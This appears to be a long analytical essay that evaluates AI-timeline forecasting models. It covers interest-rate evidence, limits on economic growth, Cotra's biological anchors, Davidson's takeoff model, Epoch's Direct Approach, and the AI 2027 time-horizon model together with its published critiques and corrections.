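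Shorter timelines have much larger effects. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13. In the data that Chow and his co-authors examined, real rates never went above 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

This evidence applies to a forecast as a whole rather than to single draws. A draw in which AI transforms the economy in 2030 is compatible with low interest rates in 2026 if investors did not expect it. Low rates conflict with a forecast that gives early arrival a high probability, because investors, who have money at stake, apparently do not.

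The forecaster can reply that investors are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that this is possible and point out that anyone who believes it can bet on rising rates. The bet is risky because rates could fall first, or AI could kill everyone before the market corrects.

Other replies dispute the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household, but the people who gain from AI may not be the ones who buy government bonds.

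Two models by the same economist predict very different interest rates under transformative AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households that are richer when AI arrives will control more of its labour. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. In Maresca's second paper, workers who can't invest in risky assets save heavily to protect their purchasing power. The financial news site Blockworks reports that the risk-free rate in that model falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca says that the first paper's forecast of 16% and the second's of zero bracket the theoretical possibilities. A constraint that allows any rate in that range will exclude few forecasts.

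Real interest rates have risen since the original post. The US 30-year real rate was around 2.5% for most of 2025. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would hold after temporary shocks pass, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. By the simple calculation above, an extra point corresponds to about a 1% chance of transformative AI per year.

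But AI doesn't seem to be the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four measures of the natural rate during the three-day windows around AI news, and found that the measures fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that interest rates fall after AI news. They studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields on US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drops were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their AGI forecasts earlier.

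Under the standard theory, this means that investors responded to good news about AI progress by expecting slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Neither is easy to believe. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI makes the rich richer and the rich save more, and that it improves government finances and so makes bonds safer.

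US central bankers also disagree about the direction of interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

If we don't know whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates, low rates can't rule out a forecast of early arrival, though a forecaster with short timelines still has to explain them. The Ramsey rule is more useful inside a growth model, where it can show that households and investors are acting on different expectations. Even there, the modeller should inspect the draws it flags before deciding whether to reject them, since Maresca's second model combines fast growth with a near-zero rate without inconsistency.

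### Is growth above 30% a year absurd?

Many economists would immediately call a draw with 30% annual growth absurd. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, through electrification, cars and computers, none of which produced a lasting acceleration. China grew by around 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. World growth has slowed since the early 1970s.

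Over a longer period, growth rates have changed much more. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, by 2% between 1870 and 1913, and by almost 5% between 1950 and 1973. That is about a fifteenfold rise in the growth rate, larger than the tenfold rise it would take to go from today's 3% to 30%. An economist in 1800 who dismissed any growth rate more than ten times the current one would have ruled out the 1950s and 1960s.

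That rise took well over a century, and AI models often produce a tenfold rise within a few years. Small economies have grown that fast. Guyana's output rose by more than 30% in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, after foreign companies began pumping oil off its coast. The world as a whole can't import equipment and engineers as Guyana did. AI might substitute for that outside help, because factories could turn out chips and robots faster than people can raise and train workers. Growth models are meant to estimate whether they could do so fast enough, so a modeller who discards every draw with annual growth above 30% has assumed the answer before running the model.

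Physical limits give a better test, because whether growth reaches them depends on how long it lasts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by 14. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 280 terawatts, less than 0.2% of the sunlight. After 35 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth. A modeller can therefore keep a draw with ten years of explosive growth, but can reject one with decades of it unless the model also makes output far less energy-intensive.

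Growth of 30% in 2027 can count as implausible. Next year's output will come almost entirely from factories, power stations and workers that already exist, so a strict limit is reasonable for that one year.

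## Models that estimate the computing power AGI requires

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer would be able and willing to pay to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson's full takeoff model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, both from 2023, are models of the same kind.

### From the human brain to a date

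Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for how crude the network designs of 2020 seemed. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training it would take:

*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α operations

*F* is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, or 10^16, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model has to learn from. Cotra set *K* and α from studies of existing networks, which gives a median of about 10^13 pieces. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience behind each piece. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run research projects might wait months. (METR's time horizon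 is a different quantity.)

Multiplying the medians gives 10^29 × *H*. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for *H* and called it her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges. She then added three estimates based on other comparisons with biology and gave each of the six "anchors" a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the compute requirement | Probability removed as too low | Weight |
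|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | About 30% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* up to about 17 minutes | About 10% | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Under 5% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | Under 5% | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | Under 5% | 15% |
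| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved | Under 5% | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

All these requirements are based on the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit. She also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until about 2040, then level off. For each year, the model multiplies this spending by the operations per dollar and finds the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the result.

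For 2050, these settings give a largest run of roughly 2 × 10^32 operations. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2020, that run is equivalent to 2 × 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms. This is above the middle of the medium-horizon range but well below the middle of the long-horizon range. With Cotra's best guesses as inputs, the full model gives probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median, then moved it to 2040 in 2022.

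### Compute levels already within reach

Some of the anchors assigned meaningful probability to compute requirements that developers could already meet. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations to train and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 operations to zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27, she reduced the probabilities by less as the requirement increased, and she made no reduction above 10^27.

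This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor. Cotra was right to also reduce the weight on the anchor as a whole, because a hypothesis deserves less belief when 30% of its probability was on something false. But she described this reduction as almost a factor of two, and losing 30% justifies only a factor of 1.4. She had other reasons for giving the lifetime anchor a weight of just 5%, including that AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a task.

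Calculating back from the final weights suggests that the cut removed between 4% and 7% of the whole distribution, close to the 5% tolerance for a prior that a modeller writes after seeing the facts. The lifetime anchor alone would fail the check badly. Cotra reports only the total probability removed for impossible and doubtful requirements, so one would have to rerun her published code to find the share that lay below AlphaStar's level.

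The same cut would remove far more today. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is a million times Cotra's lower line and 100,000 times the 10^24 operations she attributed to a human brain over 32 years.

### Spending limits and inputs without a spread

Cotra capped the cost of the largest training run at 1% of the richest country's GDP, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and expected transformative AI to be worth more than either. By 2100 the cap allows a run costing about $2 trillion. If the richest country still produces around a quarter of world output, that is about 0.25% of gross world product. The cost of a run therefore can't exceed 1% of gross world product in any draw, whereas it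 did in 39% of draws in the invented forecast. When the required run would cost more than the cap, the model correctly delays AGI.

Late draws instead rely on cheap hardware. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025 and can eventually buy up to 10^24. Reaching 10^24 would require chips to perform over 50,000 times as many operations per joule as they do now, even if the whole dollar went on electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At gains of 40% a year, that would take 32 years. Reaching it by 2100 isn't absurd, but physical limits might stop progress before then, and Cotra called her hardware forecast the least reliable part of the report.

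Cotra's forecast used a probability distribution for only one of its four components, the compute requirement. Hardware prices, spending and the rate of algorithmic progress each followed a single path, although she published conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess.

Hadshar shows how much these single paths mattered. She put forecasts from the 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, into Cotra's model and kept the compute requirement unchanged. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending made the biggest difference. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast for the century as a whole. Some of their early forecasts were less accurate than Cotra's. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch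 AI's estimates were already higher by 2023. They were more bullish than Cotra only on algorithmic progress.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until it becomes transformative. Davidson's model includes the work that earlier AI systems contribute to AI development. His milestone is AGI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that organisations could profitably use the AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority.

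Davidson's best guess, based mainly on Cotra's method, was that AGI would require 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less. The model interpolates between those points, so each increase in effective compute automates more tasks. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so automating them raises effective compute further. Investment also speeds up once companies notice how much money AI could make.

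With Davidson's chosen settings, the model gives AGI in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's review of the report cites a median of 2043, ten years earlier than without the feedback. According to the review, takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about three years, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. Effective compute has to grow more than twentyfold a year to increase by a factor of 10,000 in three years. At the 2.5-fold annual rate in the original settings, the same increase would take ten years without the feedback.

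The gap between 20% and 100% affects both takeoff and timelines. If the requirement for AGI stays the same and the gap shrinks, takeoff becomes faster but AGI arrives later, because weaker systems contribute less research beforehand. A modeller who tests the two forecasts separately could miss this.

Davidson compared the takeoff in his model with economic history by looking at how much faster each doubling of world output was than the one before. Since 1100, no doubling has taken less than a third as long as the previous one. His best guess included a couple of doublings that were each three or four times as fast as the one before, and he put the chance of one more than eight times as fast at over 20%. He also estimated that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology were held fixed.

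The original settings cap the largest training run at 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest run reaches that cap in about 2029, and its compute then grows by only about 25% a year until AI speeds up that growth. This restricts growth more than Cotra's spending assumptions do.

The model's intermediate steps can also be compared with what AI does today. If full automation needs 10^36 operations and Davidson's gap is right, AI that can do 1% of tasks needs about 10^30. A draw with a much lower requirement or a wider gap could imply that existing AI should already do a fifth of all cognitive work. A single run with best-guess settings can't show how often this happens. That requires running the model on many sampled inputs and counting the draws with this implication.

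### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach estimates the required compute from scaling laws instead of biology. A judge reads text from either a human scientist or an AI and tries to tell which it is. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, the model counts as good enough to do science, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that point. The estimate still depends on guesses about how much text the AI must produce undetected and how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one.

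Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that Epoch AI updated its estimate of the requirement to reflect that no training run so far, up to about 10^25 operations, had produced transformative AI. How much probability this removes depends on the two guesses, both of which users can change. The model also limits training costs to a share of gross world product. Unlike Cotra's model, it accepts ranges for several growth inputs as well as for the requirement.

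The forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Arrival did not happen by 2025, which lowers the chance of it happening by 2033 only slightly, from 50% to 44%. The computing requirement is also meant as an upper bound, because AI could transform science without imitating how scientists write.

### Effective compute grew much faster

Cotra's and Davidson's models fail most clearly on the growth of effective compute. The expected growth was 3.6-fold a year, and the measured growth was 10.7-fold. These figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten applied most of the report card to Cotra's report.

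Algorithmic efficiency was expected to multiply by about 1.3 each year, and physical compute by about 2.8. The measured factors were 3.0 and 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the gap between expected and measured growth. Part of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out.

Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year, so the 3.6-fold figure doesn't describe the later decades of her forecast. Crox's own comparison was 2.5-fold against about 12-fold, with more of the error in physical compute. Algorithmic progress is the largest single error in both versions.

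Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI writes that almost all the evidence suggests the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that one well-known innovation, using only part of the network for each word, gave a total gain of two or three times, and that five others gave a combined gain of less than 1.5 times. Better training data could explain some of the difference. A threefold annual gain is a reasonable estimate, but a forecaster should put a wide range around it.

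Astral Codex Ten describes the distance these models have to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow by 10^12 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

This simple division comes close to the published dates. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Faster growth alone moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32 then moved it to late 2028. His overall forecast, which allows for slower growth in spending, had a mean of 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date solely to putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

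Crox made the second change after comparing the model with the present. Crox put the best AI systems of 2024 at about 10^27 effective operations. Under Davidson's settings, those systems should have automated much less than 1% of AI research tasks. Crox thought they could automate between 1% and 10%, chose 2.5%, and reduced the requirement to match. This is a sensible use of the model's intermediate predictions, but Crox admits that the 2.5% is a judgement. The measured growth rates support 2034 better than 2030.

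The updated model also has a new problem with hardware progress. In Crox's central run, hardware becomes about 10,000 times as efficient in the two years around full automation, compared with recent gains of 35% to 60% a year. The model allows only one year between designing a chip and producing it, which is too short to build new factories, so this part of the takeoff violates the resource constraint even if the date of AGI is right. Algorithms also improve by a factor of a million or more in those two years, but factories don't limit that improvement.

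### What the critics saw

Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of distributions for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also expected faster algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees. He thinks distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress and left more room for very early AGI.

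The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If chips keep improving for long enough, even repeating evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now looks likely to arrive before chip progress ends. This is a good answer for draws where AGI arrives early, but Nostalgebraist's objection still applies to the late ones, where spending has reached its cap and much of the growth in computing power has to come from cheaper hardware.

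Nostalgebraist pointed out, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra said she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other main component. Alexander concluded that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two weakly supported numbers could determine the result of a complicated model.

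Other critics objected to the anchors, which take up most of the report but turned out to matter less. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method and expected researchers to find a different route to AGI before the 2050s. Alexander sees no such paradigm shift so far, though he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

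### What a check in 2020 could have caught

A prior predictive check in 2020 would have shown that the model put some probability on AGI requiring no more compute than was already within reach, which Cotra noticed herself. It would also have shown that the model's predictions about the near future were far too precise. The model assumed that the compute required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, so algorithms had to become between 2.7 and 5.7 times as efficient from 2020 to 2025. The rate Epoch AI measured implies that they became about 240 times as efficient.

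Nobody could have known the 240 in advance, but Cotra's model already assumed slower progress than its main source had found. The image-recognition study found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, while Cotra's rates give between 4-fold and 11-fold over seven years. A check against past data would have revealed this gap, which Cotra had a reason for. Researchers had worked directly on those image benchmarks, and she expected slower progress on a broad goal that nobody could yet measure. Later research suggested the opposite, because progress was faster on hard tasks, where researchers had not yet found the easy improvements.

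Giving the input a distribution would have helped only if the distribution was wide enough. The evidence Cotra cited from several fields put halving times between 13 and 36 months. If that range is the 80% interval of a lognormal, the chance of a halving time as short as the measured 7.6 months is about 0.4%. Doubling the interval's width on a logarithmic scale, to about 8 to 60 months, raises the chance to 9%. A prior predictive check could have shown that the growth rate needed a distribution, but choosing its width would still have required judgement about how misleading narrow benchmarks could be.

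The arrival dates in Cotra's model would have passed a prior predictive check, because neither a median of 2050 nor a chance of about 8% by 2030 broke any physical or economic limit. Alexander objects that the model gave less than 10% to timelines as short as those that are now typical. But AGI by 2030 is still a forecast, and an event with an 8% chance can happen without proving a model wrong. Researchers have measured the growth of effective compute, so the evidence against that part of the model is much stronger than the evidence against its arrival date.

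The missing spread matters most for the early tail. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report but defended it as a way to set limits on the date. For that purpose, a forecaster needs the fastest plausible growth rate more than the most likely one, but Cotra's best-guess forecast included only the most likely rate.

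## Models that extrapolate task length

Task-length models extend METR's time-horizon trend and don't use a compute requirement. The best-known example accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model has distributions for most of its inputs, whereas Cotra had none for her growth rates. But one of the most influential inputs, the rate at which the doublings get faster, is a single number.

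### The AI 2027 timelines model

The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Each draw works like this:

1. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds four times in five, starts at exactly 15 minutes in April 2025.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.
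3. About 40% of draws are exponential, so every doubling takes as long as the first. About 40% are superexponential, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In a smaller group, the doublings get slower.
4. Progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research.
5. The draw ends when the horizon reaches the forecaster's target, plus a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast.

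Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested, had an 80% horizon of fifteen minutes and a 50% horizon of about an hour. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, who now works at METR, set the target at 1.5 months of human work, while Eli Lifland set it at ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. Lifland's inputs gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder.

### Why the horizon becomes infinite

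Let *T* be the length of the first doubling. On the superexponential curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

*t* = *T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first one. Solving for *n* gives the horizon *H* at time *t*, where *H*₀ is the starting horizon:

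*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *t* ÷ 10*T*)^(−6.58)

The exponent, ln 2 ÷ ln 0.9, is negative, so the formula divides by zero when *t* reaches 10*T* and the bracket becomes zero. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, in January 2029. The date does not depend on the starting horizon or the target.

The target matters little on this curve, as the next table shows. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the speedup from AI and the final months of cost-cutting.

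| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The longer target adds 28 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential curve. A forecaster who raises the target because they distrust METR's tasks will therefore delay the forecast very little if they use the superexponential curve.

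The 10% reduction matters much more. The horizon becomes infinite after *T* divided by the reduction, which is 90 months for a reduction of 5% and 30 months for one of 15%.

The first doubling time does have a distribution. A lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months has a median of 4.7 months, close to the stated 4.5, and a σ of 0.50. A superexponential draw reaches an infinite horizon within five years if its first doubling takes six months or less. About 68% of superexponential draws do so, and 97% reach an infinite horizon within ten years. The superexponential curve has about 40% of the weight, so roughly 27% of all draws have an infinite horizon by April 2030. These shares leave out the AI speedup, which can only raise them.

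The forecast never uses the infinite values, since each draw stops at its target. The 68% is therefore the share of superexponential draws that would reach any required horizon, however long, by April 2030, not the share of forecasts that are broken.

A few of these draws have already proved wrong. By December 2026, twenty months after the start, 4% of the superexponential draws have an infinite horizon and 19% have passed Jurkovic's target of 1.5 months. No public model is close to a 1.5-month horizon at 80% reliability. Nobody could have ruled these draws out in April 2025, but anyone who runs the model today should discard them.

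### A physicist's tests

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived the same formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and evaluated it for 2030. With the median inputs, the result is the complex number −2542 − 11372*i*, because the bracket is negative by 2030 and a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value.

A Reddit user ran another test by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon could do nothing at all. The median moved to 2035. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 extra doublings, which add more than 13 years to a typical exponential draw before any AI speedup, but only eight months to a superexponential draw with Lifland's target. The superexponential draws therefore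 kept the peak in place while the others moved later.

The most damaging test was to run the model backwards. The code multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a factor that starts at about 1.1, so AI already makes this research about 10% faster. The factor grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress until the superhuman coder arrives, when it reaches 8.5 in Lifland's version, for example. (The code averages this factor with 1, because AI help doesn't produce more computing power.) Under the same rule in reverse, the factor shrinks and soon falls below 1.

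With Jurkovic's median inputs, titotal found a speed of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI assistance was slowing research down by 40%. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

The critique describes the model's implied change since 2022 as a 66% speedup, but 1.1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.83, which is an 83% speedup. Both 1.1 and 0.6 are rounded, so the implied speedup could be anywhere from about 60% to 110%. Even 60% is twice the top of Jurkovic's range.

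### The model the forecasters preferred

Lifland and Jurkovic put more trust in a second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. It then extrapolates the time-horizon curve to a lower target and adds a series of guessed delays for skills the benchmark doesn't test. With median inputs, the time-horizon step takes about 18 months and the other steps take 24.5 months, so the curve matters less in this model.

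The write-up showed an S-shaped curve through past RE-Bench scores, with a guessed ceiling. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve had almost levelled off already, and on that curve AI would never match the best human. The code didn't use the write-up's curve, but a range of dates that each forecaster entered for this step. The curve's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

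One of the delays was also inconsistent with the rest of the model. It was based on horizons doubling every three months at that stage, but the simulation had already reached that doubling time eight doublings earlier. In superexponential draws, the doubling time would by then have fallen to 1.3 months.

The AI Futures Project replied that the RE-Bench curve had informed the forecasters' ranges, and that it is reasonable to widen an extrapolation by judgement when the trend leaves out real uncertainty. The second point is right, and Lifland's range is far more believable than the curve's. But the project also agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose, and left it out of the replacement model.

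### The case for the curve

One defence of the superexponential curve, anticipated by titotal, is that it only has to be a good approximation up to the target. The AI Futures Project made much the same argument in its late 2025 reply. The forecasters didn't believe the formula was exactly right, but they had found no equally simple one that matched their views better.

They also answered the nanosecond test. In their view, the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. The 4.5 months was an estimate for AI with a 15-minute horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By this rule, a 15-nanosecond AI would need 16 years for its first doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the test as an objection to the curve, but it doesn't make the target matter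 any more than before, because the target is at the opposite end of the curve from the starting horizon.

The forecasters' main argument relied on the fact that METR measures tasks by how long they take people. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length, so its horizon is infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to go from 15 minutes to infinity over a finite increase in compute, which an exponential curve can't do. METR's researchers made a similar argument in their original paper.

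To make an infinite horizon seem less strange, Lifland imagined human programmers working 100 times as fast. Suppose a programmer has only a 2% chance of finishing an enormous project in the normal time. The accelerated programmer can try 100 times in that period, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise success, which is hard on a project that large.

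The project's other argument was that later doublings should need less additional compute because the skills they require are more general. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 takes planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these for one long project gets better at them for nearly all long projects.

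However, titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way, since AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for an afternoon's work than for a year's. titotal also points out that METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. If success keeps getting rarer as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon. That possibility already appears in the original write-up.

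The argument from infinity correctly implies that growth has to become superexponential at some point if AI is going to surpass people at every task length. But it doesn't justify starting this at 15 minutes or setting the reduction at 10%. Growth could stay close to exponential until horizons reach months or years, and the project accepted that this was conceivable. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of doublings at various horizons without looking at what his estimates implied for the formula. He expected substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons.

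METR's task data offer some evidence on this. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The model's 15-minute starting point lies inside that range. Outside it, difficulty rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of human time. If AI ability on this scale grows steadily, doublings should become harder once the horizon passes 30 minutes and then stay about equally hard, without the 10% discount. The data include too few long tasks to test Lifland's expectation about weeks and months.

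### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project agreed that the backward run had exposed a bug. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate only the part of the speedup factor above 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the factor should have been 1.87, but the published code gave 3.06. The corrected factor can't fall below 1 in any year. This fix alone moved the median nine months later.

The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their corrections and some smaller fixes by the project moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

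Lifland also withdrew an argument for acceleration based on companies releasing new models sooner after training. If that delay has been shrinking, models have been released closer together than they were finished, so progress has been slower than it looks from release dates. An update in May 2025 had already replaced the single 10% reduction with a distribution and let many draws begin with exponential growth and accelerate later. The project also added a statement that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

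Its forecasters kept the superexponential curve, and by the end of 2025 they thought they should have given it more weight than the original share, which they put at 45%. The model that replaced this one in December 2025 uses the same formula, with a median reduction of 8%.

They rejected a request to put uncertainty on the starting horizon, partly because it would barely change the result. They are right that the effect is small. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered is only 1.2 doublings, which, with Lifland's target, changes the date by about five months on the exponential curve and one month on the superexponential curve. But the change on the superexponential curve is this small only because of the assumption that critics were questioning.

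### Curves that agree until now

To show how little the past data constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the AI 2027 formula with its inputs free to vary, and in the resulting fit each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The other, named "quadexp", had a growth rate that rises gradually and never becomes infinite. Both curves have three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, the AI 2027 formula gives an infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

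The critique then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and endorsed none of them. They give these dates for the two forecasters' targets:

| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's medians and AI speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
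| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves' predictions for mid-2026 have since proved wrong. The AI 2027 curve in the table includes the bug, so its error is stronger evidence against the published model than against superexponential growth in general.

Running the curves backwards doesn't settle the matter either. METR's data give GPT-3, from mid-2020, an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Without any AI speedup, the 10% curve gives about four seconds for that date, while an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives an eighth of a second. The 10% curve is closer, but an exponential that doubles every seven months is closer still, at three seconds. The AI Futures Project noted that its superexponential curve fitted the past much better after the project fixed the bug, but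 said this was largely luck, because nobody had checked beforehand.

### What METR has measured since

Much of the public argument compared new AI systems with a curve that did not come from the model. *AI 2027* included a graph of an accelerating trend, which Lifland had drawn separately as a rough illustration and which contained a coding error of its own. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. This was far below the graph, which showed four hours by the end of that year, so a commenter took it as strong evidence against the superexponential model. But the result was close to the model's own output. With median inputs and no AI speedup, both of its main curves give about 29 minutes for the week GPT-5 came out and roughly an hour for the end of 2025.

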